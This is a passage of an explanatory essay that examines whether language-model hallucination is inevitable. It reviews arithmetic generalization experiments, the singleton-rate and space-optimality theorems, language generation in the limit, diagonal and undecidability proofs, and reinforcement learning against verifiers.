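The other rows come from three of the six remedies that Barman and colleagues tried. The column decoder gives the model each number with its digits arranged in columns and produces the answer one digit at a time, starting from the units. The added number features leave the text unchanged and attach information about each number's value to its tokens. Abacus positions, a method from earlier research, encode which column each digit belongs to but not how to carry.

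The researchers tried the remaining remedies on a different task, deciding whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. They prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to assume yes, scan from the left, and switch to no at the first negative number. This helped on short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. They also trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of up to 40 numbers, some on the answers alone and some on every intermediate step, and tested them on sequences of up to 100. With training on the steps, accuracy still collapsed, but at longer lengths. The last remedy replaced the network's softmax scoring with a function meant to preserve more information from the context.

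Barman and colleagues conclude that each remedy extends the range of a rule without fixing how the rule should continue beyond it. The Abacus result gives some reason for hope even if they are right. Telling a model which column a digit belongs to raised its accuracy on the longest numbers from zero to 34%, with the same kind of training data. The researchers themselves say that this bias "is doing most of the work". So finite data alone did not cause the plain-text models' failure, and a better bias might reduce it further.

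It is also unclear whether the models had learned a wrong rule. A model might fail on a 19-digit number because it represents long numbers badly. Similarly, a person adding such numbers in her head might lose her place, and we would not say that she means quus. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate these explanations.

### Forming a rule and applying it

Some of their other tests do separate two abilities that ordinary benchmarks combine: producing a general formula and applying it. Barman and colleagues took 214 school mathematics problems and wrote a partner for each, with a different story and different numbers but the same structure. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest at $2 each. The model had to produce the general formula, (a − b − c)d, and then apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347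 ceramic blanks, sets aside 53 and 89 of them, and sells the rest at $17 each, for a total of $3,485.

Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did almost equally well when they only had to solve the partner problems, scoring 91.6% and 90.2%. When they had to form a formula and apply it, Qwen3-32B scored 86.9% and Qwen3-8B only 72.0%. The researchers then increased the largest number in each problem to 13 digits. Qwen3-32B formed the right formula in both conditions for 191 problems, and applied it correctly in 181 of them with the original numbers but in only 90 with the larger numbers. The drop seems to come mostly from trouble with long arithmetic, because Qwen3-32B did about as badly, at 45.3%, when the researchers gave it the same larger numbers and asked for the answer without any formula.

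A model can also give correct answers without following the rule. In another test, the prompt contained a complete procedure for adding two numbers one digit at a time, and the model had to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but wrote correct steps for only 24 of those 90. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote steps that lead to 100,000 and then gave the correct answer, 96,460, so it evidently reached the sum some other way. At 35 digits, it was right 39% of the time with the procedure and 26% without it.

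Models can at least partly follow some rules that they first meet in a prompt. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports experiments in which models saw rare bigrams, or two-part sequences. In one condition, the bigrams only appeared in the prompt. In another, the models were told that the bigrams were the building blocks of a new language and asked to write a story of about 20 sentences in it. If models only echoed what they had just seen, the two conditions should give similar results, but the results reliably differed for four of the five models, all except Llama. Exposure alone had some effect on every model, so none followed the rule perfectly, though GPT-4o came close.

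### Models that reason at length or run code

The addition experiments are poor evidence about frontier models, the most capable ones that companies offer. The largest model that Barman and colleagues tested has 70 billion parameters. They switched off the Qwen models' "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and gave no model any tools. A frontier model that can run code can answer without having learned to add 35-digit numbers, provided it recognizes that the question calls for addition, copies the digits correctly into a line of code and reports the result. The programming language does the addition the same way for 35 digits as for five.

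Barman and colleagues expect that tools might help, because a tool adds structure that finite examples do not supply. Success with tools would therefore not refute their claim, which is about learning from examples alone. But they also accept that developers can add the missing structure, which is hard to reconcile with Armendariz's claim that no new technique will escape the problem. Their warning about testing still applies to every model, because a high score on familiar or slightly harder cases is little evidence of how the model will perform on cases much further from those tested.

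### Whether an invented citation breaks a rule

Addition suits Kripke's argument because anyone who has grasped the rule can work out a sum she has never seen. The format of a legal citation follows rules of that kind too, and ChatGPT extended them to *Varghese*. But no rule determines which case is on a given page, so a model could learn every rule of citation exactly as lawyers intend it, rather than a quus-like variant, and still lack that information.

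Even if ChatGPT broke a broader rule, such as "cite only decisions that exist", its error was not a failure to extend a pattern to new cases. It lacked a fact and gave an answer anyway. A lawyer follows that rule by looking the case up, or by leaving the citation out if she can't find it. A model would not learn which decisions exist from more examples of lawyers obeying the rule.

Kripke's example better fits another error Armendariz warns about, in which a language model is given a real court opinion and misstates the holding. People learn to read opinions from examples and then apply the skill to opinions they have never seen. A model may have learned something that resembles this skill on ordinary opinions but fails on unusual ones.

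## What finite training data imply

A model that lacks a fact has a different problem from one that misapplies a rule, and statistics explains the first problem better than Kripke's example does. Armendariz's first premise is that language models learn from finite data. In April 2026, Kalai and colleagues published a theorem in *Nature* that starts from the same premise and derives a minimum error rate for base models, which holds even if every sentence in the corpus is true. The proof also shows which further assumptions the result requires.

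### Producing true statements and recognizing them

The proof compares producing valid statements with distinguishing them from false ones. The plausible texts a model might output fall into two sets, valid texts, V, and errors, E. "I don't know" counts as valid. The corpus comes from a distribution p that contains no errors, and the trained model has a distribution p̂. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to texts in E.

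Any such model can also serve as a classifier. A tester picks a text, which half the time comes from p and is therefore valid, and half the time is a random error from E. The classifier looks up the probability that the model gives to the text and accepts the text as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of texts it misclassifies (iiv stands for "is it valid"), then

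err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of two comes from looking separately at the false texts the classifier accepts and the valid texts it rejects.

If the classifier accepts a false text, the model gave that text a probability above 1/|E|, so the text adds more than 1/|E| to the model's error rate. The same text adds only 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate, because that is the probability of drawing it in the test. Each accepted false text therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

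If the classifier rejects a valid text, the model gave that text a probability of 1/|E| or less. Valid texts make up half of the test, so the total probability p gives to texts at or below this threshold is twice the rate of errors from rejecting valid texts. If the model gives these texts about as much total probability as p does, the valid ones receive at most |V|/|E| in total, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors.

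The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ accounts for the approximation marked by "about" in the last step, and is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total that p gives them.

Suppose the birthdays of 1,000 people come up equally often in writing, and the corpus gives 800 of them. There are 1,000 true birthday statements and 364,000 false ones. A model memorizes the 800, gives them 80% of its probability, and spreads the other 20% evenly over all 365 dates for each of the remaining 200 people. Each of these 73,000 guesses gets slightly less than 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects them all. It wrongly rejects the 200 that are true, which make up 10% of the test. The model's minimum error rate is therefore twice 10%, minus 0.3% for |V|/|E|, or 19.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365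 of 20%, or 19.9%.

Another model could output only the 800 birthdays. It would make no errors, although it is just as bad as a classifier. The theorem still holds because this model gives the 800 statements all of its probability while p gives them 80%, so δ is 20% and the bound falls below zero. The theorem therefore only constrains models with a small δ.

### Why pretraining makes δ small

The model that only repeats 800 birthdays is a very bad predictor. It gives the other 200 a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so one new document that mentions any of them makes its average loss infinite.

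Kalai and colleagues give a more general argument. For any model, they multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s equals the difference between the total probabilities that the model and p assign to those texts, so its size is δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. The argument assumes that the network can make this adjustment. It also concerns the average loss on new text from p, because a model that only memorized its training documents would have very low loss on them.

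A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A fully calibrated weather forecaster sees rain on 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance, and likewise for every other percentage. δ involves only a single threshold, and even a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero. Pretraining seems to produce better calibration than a small δ requires. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning.

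Since calibration is a condition of the theorem, a model that never errs on facts it could not have learned must be miscalibrated. Kalai and colleagues accept this in their 2025 preprint, writing that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". They point out that anyone could build a program that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor model of how people write.

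### Facts that appear once

Calculating a number from the theorem requires knowing how badly a model must do as a classifier. Kalai and colleagues work this out for arbitrary facts. They assume that each question has one correct answer, which is chosen at random independently of the answers to other questions and can be written in only one way. The corpus contains N examples, each pairing a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". Users' questions come from the same distribution as those in the corpus.

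The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the corpus answers exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method then produces a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. For birthdays it is 364. The 2 in the numerator is the number of valid responses, which are the right date and "I don't know". The term with N allows for an unrepresentative sample.

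If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20% and δ is negligible, the wrong-answer term subtracts about half a percentage point from the bound. With a million training examples, the sampling term subtracts another 11.8 points, leaving a minimum error rate of about 8%. With a billion examples, it subtracts only half a point, and the minimum is about 19%. With 100,000 examples, the bound is below zero and therefore uninformative. The usual summary, that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% errors, is therefore a fair approximation only for very large corpora.

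No better bound is possible in this setting. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated method whose error rate stays at or just below 20% for a billion examples.

The idea of counting singletons comes from Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 beetles, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the catch, Turing's estimate of the chance that the next beetle belongs to a new species is 20%. The reasoning is that a beetle picked at random from the 100 has a 20% chance of being one of those 20, which are the only beetles whose species would be missing from the other 99. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the total probability of everything that has not yet turned up.

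If 20% of the birthday mentions in a corpus are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further mentions will concern people whose birthday the corpus never gave. A calibrated model gives dates for these people about as often as the corpus would, and each date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If the model answered "I don't know" for all of them, it would give that response more often than people do in the corpus, and δ would rise to match. The percentages are of mentions, not people, so Einstein, whose birthday comes up often, counts for much more than someone with a single obituary.

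Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version that did not include prompts or "I don't know" responses. Their example is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. People write such posts, so a good predictor should treat them as fairly likely, but almost every such sentence a model could generate is false. If half of these posts in the training data report something that appears there only once, a calibrated model will make up about half of the ones it writes.

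Kalai and Vempala assume a corpus of true documents from an unchanging world, with at most one fact in each document and far more possible falsehoods than facts. They also assume that facts are "regular", meaning that the corpus gives no reason to think any one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. They admit that real text may violate these assumptions in ways that could make a model less likely to err, for instance by including several related facts in one document.

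Kalai and Vempala expect many facts to appear only once even in training data drawn from the whole web, because developers deliberately remove duplicates and because, in many kinds of data, the share of items that occur once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. A larger corpus would then add new one-off facts about as fast as it repeated old ones. This supports Armendariz's claim that greater scale will not eliminate falsehoods, at least for base models and facts of this kind.

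The experimental evidence is from very small models. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, on data in which they controlled the share of facts that appeared only once. Hallucination rose roughly linearly from about zero as that share grew. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, made the models less well calibrated and in some cases halved hallucination. Both results fit the formula, but they don't show how large the effect is in a frontier model.

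### Ordinary questions and learnable rules

The theorem supports Armendariz's argument in part, since finite data do guarantee errors if the facts are arbitrary and the model is calibrated. But he expects the errors on inputs outside the domain of the training data, whereas the theorem's questions come from the same distribution as the data. A model errs on an ordinary question like "When was she born?" because the corpus lacks the answer. For a lawyer, a routine request for a docket number or a filing date can therefore be as risky as a question about an unusual point of law.

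Armendariz could reply that a question lies outside the domain whenever its answer is missing from the corpus. This definition would make his account consistent with the theorem but undercut his practical advice, because a lawyer could no longer recognize risky questions by their novelty.

Kalai and colleagues treat unusual inputs as a separate source of error. They expect error rates to be higher when users' questions differ from those in the training text. For example, they suggest that some models may err when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because the trick version is rare in that text. This source of error is much closer to what Armendariz describes, but Kalai and colleagues don't prove a minimum rate for it.

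The singleton bound does not apply to facts that follow from a learnable rule. Kalai and Vempala write that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts, such as that 572 is less than 120,523, because a model can work them out from a rule without having seen them. Addition is also systematic, so finite data alone do not force errors in Armendariz's main example, plus and quus.

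Models do fail at arithmetic, as Barman and colleagues found, but Kalai and colleagues would attribute this to a poor model, meaning one that cannot represent the rule or has not learned it well. Their clearest example is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much data it is trained on.

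The architecture does make this error inevitable, but a model that reads the whole sentence can avoid it. The miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK" are a similar case. DeepSeek-R1, which is related to DeepSeek-V3 but reasons at length before answering, spells the word out letter by letter and counts the Ds correctly.

### Facts the model has seen

Invented book and article references are still hard to explain this way, because most real titles appear many times in a corpus. Kalai and Vempala suggested that models might lack the capacity to store them all. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) turned this suggestion into a theorem.

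Their setting has no missing mass, because the model has seen every fact. The training data are perfect, and every statement the model has not seen is false. The facts follow no pattern and are a tiny fraction of all plausible statements. The model only has to score each statement from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a fact, and its only constraint is memory.

Guo and Li prove that the least memory needed per fact equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the scores of facts and the scores of non-facts, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The formula becomes simple if the model has to accept every fact:

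bits per fact = log₂(1/ε)

where ε is the share of non-facts that it wrongly accepts. Suppose there are a million real citations and a trillion plausible fakes. With 10 bits per real citation, ε is 1/1,024, so the model accepts every real citation along with about a billion fakes. Each further bit per citation halves the number of fakes.

When training penalizes scores by their logarithm, as pretraining does with next-token probabilities, a model with limited memory does best to give every fact a high score and each non-fact either zero or the same high score. The model is then as confident about some fake citations as about real ones, and a stricter threshold cannot separate them. Guo and Li observed this tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in larger pretrained models fine-tuned on the identification numbers of real books.

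It is less clear that memory is scarce in a model with hundreds of billions of weights. Guo and Li argue that the memory available for any one family of random facts may be much smaller than the total, because language and reasoning patterns reduce the training loss more and so take priority. This is plausible, but they do not measure it in a commercial model. If they are right, external documents help because the model no longer has to store the facts in its weights.

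Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) study this competition between rules and facts in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*. They split the information a model retains about its training data into three parts: the rules, the arbitrary facts that do not follow from them, and a leftover record of which examples happened to be in the training set. If the total is fixed, more information about one part leaves less for the others.

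Suppose a model can retain 10 nats for each arbitrary fact (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and has to recognize all of them. If all 10 go to the facts, Xu and colleagues' bound implies that the model must accept at least about one in 22,000 false statements. If learning rules takes 3 of the 10, the minimum rises to about one in 1,100. Learning rules may therefore reduce a model's accuracy on facts, even though it can learn the rules themselves without any statistical need for error.

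Xu and colleagues tested this with small transformers trained on an artificial web of facts, each written as three symbols for an entity, a relation and another entity. Some facts follow from others by a rule. In their real-world parallel, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother, so a model needs to store only the first two facts and the rule. With the amounts of training data held constant, models that had to learn more rules accepted more false statements about the arbitrary facts, and the effect was smaller in larger models. The theory assumes that the rules are independent of the facts, and its bounds don't determine how real training divides up the memory. The experiments are suggestive at best, because they count false statements but don't measure the information.

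### Avoiding falsehood by saying less

A model could avoid all these errors by repeating only what is in its training data. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this is the only way to avoid them in Kalai and Vempala's setting. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside the training data. Every hallucination is an innovation because the training data are true. Das and Srivastava prove that nearly all innovations are also hallucinations.

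The proof relies on two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, that facts are rare and that they are regular. If there are at least 10,000 unseen statements for every fact, then with 99% probability, at least 99% of a model's innovation falls on false statements. This result does not depend on calibration, so making a model less calibrated won't help if it still generates new statements about arbitrary facts. A larger corpus helps only if it makes the model innovate less.

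Das and Srivastava also trained n-gram models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that innovation closely tracked hallucination. But their judges, one human and four language models, decided only whether each generated text could be a review, not whether its statements were true.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its setup, an adversary secretly picks a language, meaning any infinite set of strings, from a list given to the algorithm. The adversary reveals the language's strings one at a time, in any order, eventually revealing every one. After each string, the algorithm must output a new string that belongs to the language. It receives only correct examples and no feedback on its outputs.

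Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm wins this game for every countable list of languages (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). It may make mistakes at first, but after some finite number of steps it never makes another. At every step it has seen only finitely many examples, and it has no access to the truth about its own outputs. Armendariz's premises about data and truth therefore do not entail his conclusion for learning systems in general.

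The result does not guarantee that the algorithm can detect when it has stopped making mistakes, and for infinite lists there may be no fixed number of examples that is enough to make it stop. The proof also does not cover neural networks trained to predict text.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes how the algorithm succeeds by choosing its output cautiously. At each step it keeps a sequence of languages that fit all the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and outputs a string from a language far along the sequence. Suppose the list has only two languages, all strings and all strings of even length, and every example so far has an even length. The algorithm cannot determine which language the adversary picked, but another even-length string is safe because it belongs to both.

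Das and Srivastava's result differs because they make a different assumption about unseen truths. In the game, the examples and the list of candidates together give the algorithm evidence about which new strings are valid. The assumption that facts are regular rules out such evidence. Examples can similarly provide evidence about an unwritten inequality between two numbers, but not about an unpublished birthday.

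Even in the game, a cautious algorithm may draw its outputs from an ever smaller part of the language as examples come in, so that everything it outputs is valid but most of the language never appears. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs. They compare the algorithm's early mistakes, made while it still draws on too broad a language, to hallucination.

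They left open whether an algorithm has to sacrifice breadth in this way, as Charikar and Pabbaraju noted in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas took up the question in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024). Kalai and colleagues summarize the result as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data will either generate invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

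The severity of this trade-off depends on how one measures breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites a newer algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that makes only finitely many mistakes for any countable list of candidate languages and still covers at least half of the true language in the long run. Half is the best possible guarantee, because the adversary's examples may use up the other half.

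Panigrahi and colleagues ask what changes if an algorithm may keep making mistakes forever, as real models do, but only at a limited rate. For every rate above zero, they construct a collection of languages that an algorithm can generate at that error rate but at no lower one. They also construct a collection for which an adversary can prevent any algorithm from ever producing a correct string. All of these collections are uncountable, meaning that no numbered list could include all the languages in any one of them. Every collection of languages defined by grammars or computer programs is countable, so these results have little bearing on grammar or arithmetic.

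They may matter more for arbitrary facts. If any infinite set of statements could turn out to be the true one, there are uncountably many possibilities. The adversary can then defeat the algorithm by always naming statements that the algorithm has not yet output, so that no output ever turns out to be true.

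## What the computability proofs show

The adversary in the last example wins by deciding what is true after seeing the algorithm's output. The best-known proof that hallucination is inevitable relies on the same idea. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines a language model as any computer program that takes a string of text, always finishes, and returns another string.

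### The diagonal proof

Xu and colleagues imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer. A model hallucinates in that world if it gets at least one question wrong, no matter how many examples it has trained on.

The proof starts with a list of models, which can be infinite as long as a program could generate it. Each model appears once for every stage of its training. A second list contains all possible questions. The table shows a corner of the resulting grid, with made-up numbers as answers.

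| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **1** | 2 | 5 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 7 | **6** | 9 |
| Model 4 | 3 | 7 | 2 | **5** |
| Truth A | 5 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Truth B | 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 |

Truth A adds one to each number on the diagonal, shown in bold. Model 1 answers 4 to question 1, so the correct answer is 5. Model 2 answers 1 to question 2, so the correct answer is 2, even though the other three models agree on 7. If the grid continues forever, every model on the list is wrong about at least one question. Georg Cantor invented this method to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others.

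Truth B makes every model wrong infinitely often. For example, the correct answer to question 3 is one more than the largest answer that models 1 to 3 give to it. Model 2 is therefore wrong about question 2 and every later question. The actual proof uses strings of text instead of numbers but works the same way.

The proof also applies to larger models, combinations of models and models prompted to reason step by step. Each is still a program, so someone could define a ground truth that contradicts its output.

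### A truth that depends on the models

The proof starts with the models and defines a truth that contradicts them, so it does not show that every model is wrong about a truth chosen in advance, such as the record of decided cases.

A simple program gets truth B right every time. It runs the listed models up to the right row on the question, takes the largest answer and adds one. This program counts as a language model under the definition Xu and colleagues use, but it is not on the list. Adding it to the list would produce a new truth that contradicts it, and another program would get that truth right.

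The proof also works for a single model, using a list of its own training stages. But different models may fail on different ground truths. Xu and colleagues have therefore proved that no training procedure produces a perfect model for every ground truth that a program could compute, whereas developers only need a procedure that works for the actual world.

In the stronger version of the theorem by Suzuki and colleagues, there is a single ground-truth function on which every model makes errors. No program can compute this function, because that program would itself be a model that makes no errors. The record of decided cases, by contrast, is computable, since a program can look up any case in it.

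Xu and colleagues extend their conclusion to real models on the grounds that the formal world "is a part of the real world". This follows only if people ask questions whose answers are like truth A or truth B, and the proof gives no reason to think they do. For example, the answer to a question about which page a judgment begins on does not depend on what any model outputs.

Xu and colleagues prove a special case that is closer to ordinary questions. For any model, there is some ordering of items, such as events by date, for which the model learns the order of earlier items and then gets the order of two new ones wrong. If nothing in the training data indicates which of two events came first, a model can only guess. But the real order of events is not chosen to contradict the model's guesses, so the model should be right about half the time.

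They also identify problems whose difficulty doesn't depend on what a model outputs. One is listing every string of n characters from a two-character alphabet. There are about a million such strings when n is 20, and the number doubles with each added character. No model whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n can list them all once n is large enough. Such problems limit real models and are a good reason to check a model's answers in mathematics and logic. But looking up a docket number takes almost no computation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities, which would include the invention of *Varghese*.

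### Arguments from undecidability

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) applies this result to language models. Any model that answers every such question with yes or no must be wrong infinitely often. If it were wrong only finitely often, someone could correct those errors with a table of exceptions and would then have the program that Turing proved impossible.

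This argument is better than the diagonal proof in one respect, because the truth about which programs stop is the same for every model. However, this argument assumes the model must answer yes or no. Another program could run the code for a minute, answer "yes" if it stops, and otherwise answer "I don't know". It would leave many questions unanswered but would never be wrong.

Mohsin and colleagues also restate the diagonal proof and conclude that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", because each model fails on infinitely many inputs. Their proof of this contains a mistake. To choose which model to contradict on question k, they take the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so they contradict each model only once. The original proof does not have this problem, but a model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still fail very rarely.

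In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) make the broader claim that every stage of a model's operation, from the training data to a final fact-check, has a non-zero chance of producing what they call a "structural hallucination". They treat the model as a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory and time. Since no general method can predict whether such a machine will stop, they reason that a model cannot determine in advance what it will generate, and so might generate anything, including falsehoods.

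A system can be reliable without predicting its output before computing it, as a calculator is. Turing's result rules out a single method for deciding whether any given program stops, but people can still prove that some programs always stop or always give the right answer. Real language models also have a maximum output length, so they always stop.

A simpler argument for a non-zero chance of error is that softmax gives every token some probability, so random sampling could in principle produce any text. But the chance of a given falsehood might be one in a trillion, and developers can exclude improbable tokens from sampling.

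Banerjee and colleagues also use very broad definitions of hallucination. In one proof, a model states that there are true facts beyond its training data, and they count this statement as a hallucination even if it is true, because the training data cannot verify it. In their proof about fact-checking, an output is a hallucination if it differs by even one character from the output of an ideal model, so a correct paraphrase would count as one.

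Their only demonstration is a prompt that asks for a five-word sentence preceded by notes that count down the words left, at intervals of five, for as long as possible. They say the expected response "begins at infinity" because the notes could go on forever. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all failed to produce it. A person couldn't write it either, but could explain why.

### Combining partial knowledge

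In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) treats answering a question as an auction inside the model, where components such as attention heads each have some knowledge and compete to influence the output. Ideally, the process would report the components' knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what they supply, use every relevant component, and give the best answer their knowledge allows. Karpowicz uses a theorem from economics about auctions and similar mechanisms to prove that no process can do all four when the components compete over a fact they all hold.

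The result depends on that condition. Karpowicz says that it does not prove "that every model or every query must fail", and that it establishes excess confidence rather than falsehood.

A second version of Karpowicz's theorem, about components that output probabilities, relies on a standard inequality. Suppose two components give the next word in a document probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their losses are about 0.11 and 0.69, which average 0.40. If the model averages the two probabilities, it gives the word a probability of 0.7, and its loss is about 0.36. This is lower than the components' average loss, and the difference is the kind of excess that Karpowicz measures. It appears here even though the model has become more confident in the right word.

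In the third version, about the transformer itself, the size of the excess depends on how one divides the network into components. A different division changes the excess but not the output, so the excess cannot determine whether an answer is true.

Karpowicz's own example includes a response that avoids falsehood. A user asks how trade talks ended, and the model has information about the talks but not their outcome. It could invent a 15% cut in tariffs, or it could say that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement but that it doesn't know the outcome. Karpowicz objects that users may find the second response unsatisfying, which is a drawback, but a different one from being misled.

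### How much data is enough

Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct data can make errors as rare as one likes. They conclude that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the limit shown by the diagonal proof. Their proof uses an algorithm called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question in the training data with its answer and returns an empty string for any other question. They use it only to prove the theorem and don't recommend it for practical use.

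The error rate of such a program is at most the share of users' questions that its training data do not contain. If a question makes up a share p of all questions, the probability that it is missing from m training examples is

(1 − p)^m ≈ e^(−pm)

Suppose one question in a billion is about a certain person's birthday. After a billion training examples, there is still a 37% chance that the question has never appeared, and it takes about 4.6 billion examples to reduce that to 1%. One such question hardly matters, but questions about many people's obscure birthdays may together make up a large share of all questions. The share that has never appeared in training is again the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

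A guarantee that holds for any truth and any mix of questions up to a given length requires far more data. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of up to 20 characters. For comparison, Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. A better algorithm would not help much in the worst case. Suzuki and colleagues prove that if the training examples number no more than half the possible questions, then for any algorithm there is some truth and some mix of questions on which it will be wrong at least half the time on average.

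They point out that real models may need much less data, because natural language has patterns that an algorithm can use. Grammar and arithmetic have such patterns, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays do not, so a model mostly has to memorize them. For these facts, enough data means data that contain nearly every fact people will ask about. They are right that the diagonal proof does not explain errors about such facts, but it may be impossible to collect the data that would prevent those errors.

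The theorem also assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that the future may not resemble the past, and concludes that some generalization errors are inevitable. His argument shows that past data cannot guarantee a correct answer to a new question, but an answer without a guarantee may still be correct.

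Bowen Xu also rejects the diagonal proof, partly because real inputs and outputs have limited length. The number of possible questions is therefore finite, and a model could in theory store the answer to every one. But there are 4 × 10²⁸ possible questions even when they are very short, so this probably helps little in practice.

### A database and a calculator

Kalai and colleagues reply to claims that false output is inevitable by describing a system that combines a database with a calculator. It can answer questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" or "What is 3 + 8?", and it responds "I don't know" when neither component can supply the answer.

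This does not refute the theorem of Xu and colleagues as they state it. Each question in their formal world has one correct output, so "I don't know" is usually an error, and the system makes infinitely many such errors. Bowen Xu considers this a defect in the definition of hallucination, and it does seem wrong to call an honest "I don't know" a hallucination.

Xu and colleagues partly agree. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that a model that answers any question outside its training data "will hallucinate in some formal world". For the calculator, that could be a world where the correct answer to 3 + 8 is 12. This is much like Kripke's quus, and nobody would distrust a calculator because of it.

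The system of Kalai and colleagues refutes the claim that anything that answers questions must sometimes state a falsehood, but it is much weaker evidence that developers can fix a language model. Its answers are correct because people compiled the database correctly and designed the calculator, so it depends on a reliable outside store. If the database had the wrong symbol for gold, the system would give that symbol every time it was asked.

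A language model also gets its facts from outside, through its training text, but it stores them differently from a database. A database keeps each entry separately, so it can respond "I don't know" when a search fails. A model's weights do not contain a list of entries to search, so training would have to give the model another way to recognize that it lacks an answer. Kalai and colleagues do not show with this example that training can do so.

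Armendariz could accept the example and keep his conclusion, because he is writing about systems with the three features in his premises, and this system has none of them. The system is also close to his recommendation to rely on verified sources for facts.

### The kind of inevitability they prove

The diagonal proof establishes worst-case inevitability, but only if "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer and the truth can be anything. It doesn't establish statistical inevitability, because it gives no error rate. It doesn't establish architectural inevitability either, because it applies to every program, including calculators and library catalogues. If Armendariz is right that falsehoods come from the architecture of language models, the cause must be something that distinguishes these models from other software.

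## Whether a model can tell that it is wrong

Armendariz's premise about truth does distinguish language models from calculators and library catalogues. He holds that training rewards a model for predicting text, not for getting facts right, and that a model has "no internal signal" that it is about to answer a question wrongly. Experiments bear on both claims.

### Training against an answer key

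The claim about training is accurate for pretraining but leaves out the reinforcement learning that now follows it. In this stage, a program called a verifier checks the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that pass. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, applied this method to the base version of DeepSeek-V3. They rewarded correct final answers and a simple output format, and did not constrain the reasoning.

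The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the training program works out how much better or worse each answer did than the group as a whole:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose one answer out of four is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58, so the program adjusts the weights to make the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The model was rewarded for right answers whether or not they resembled something a person had written, and during training its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

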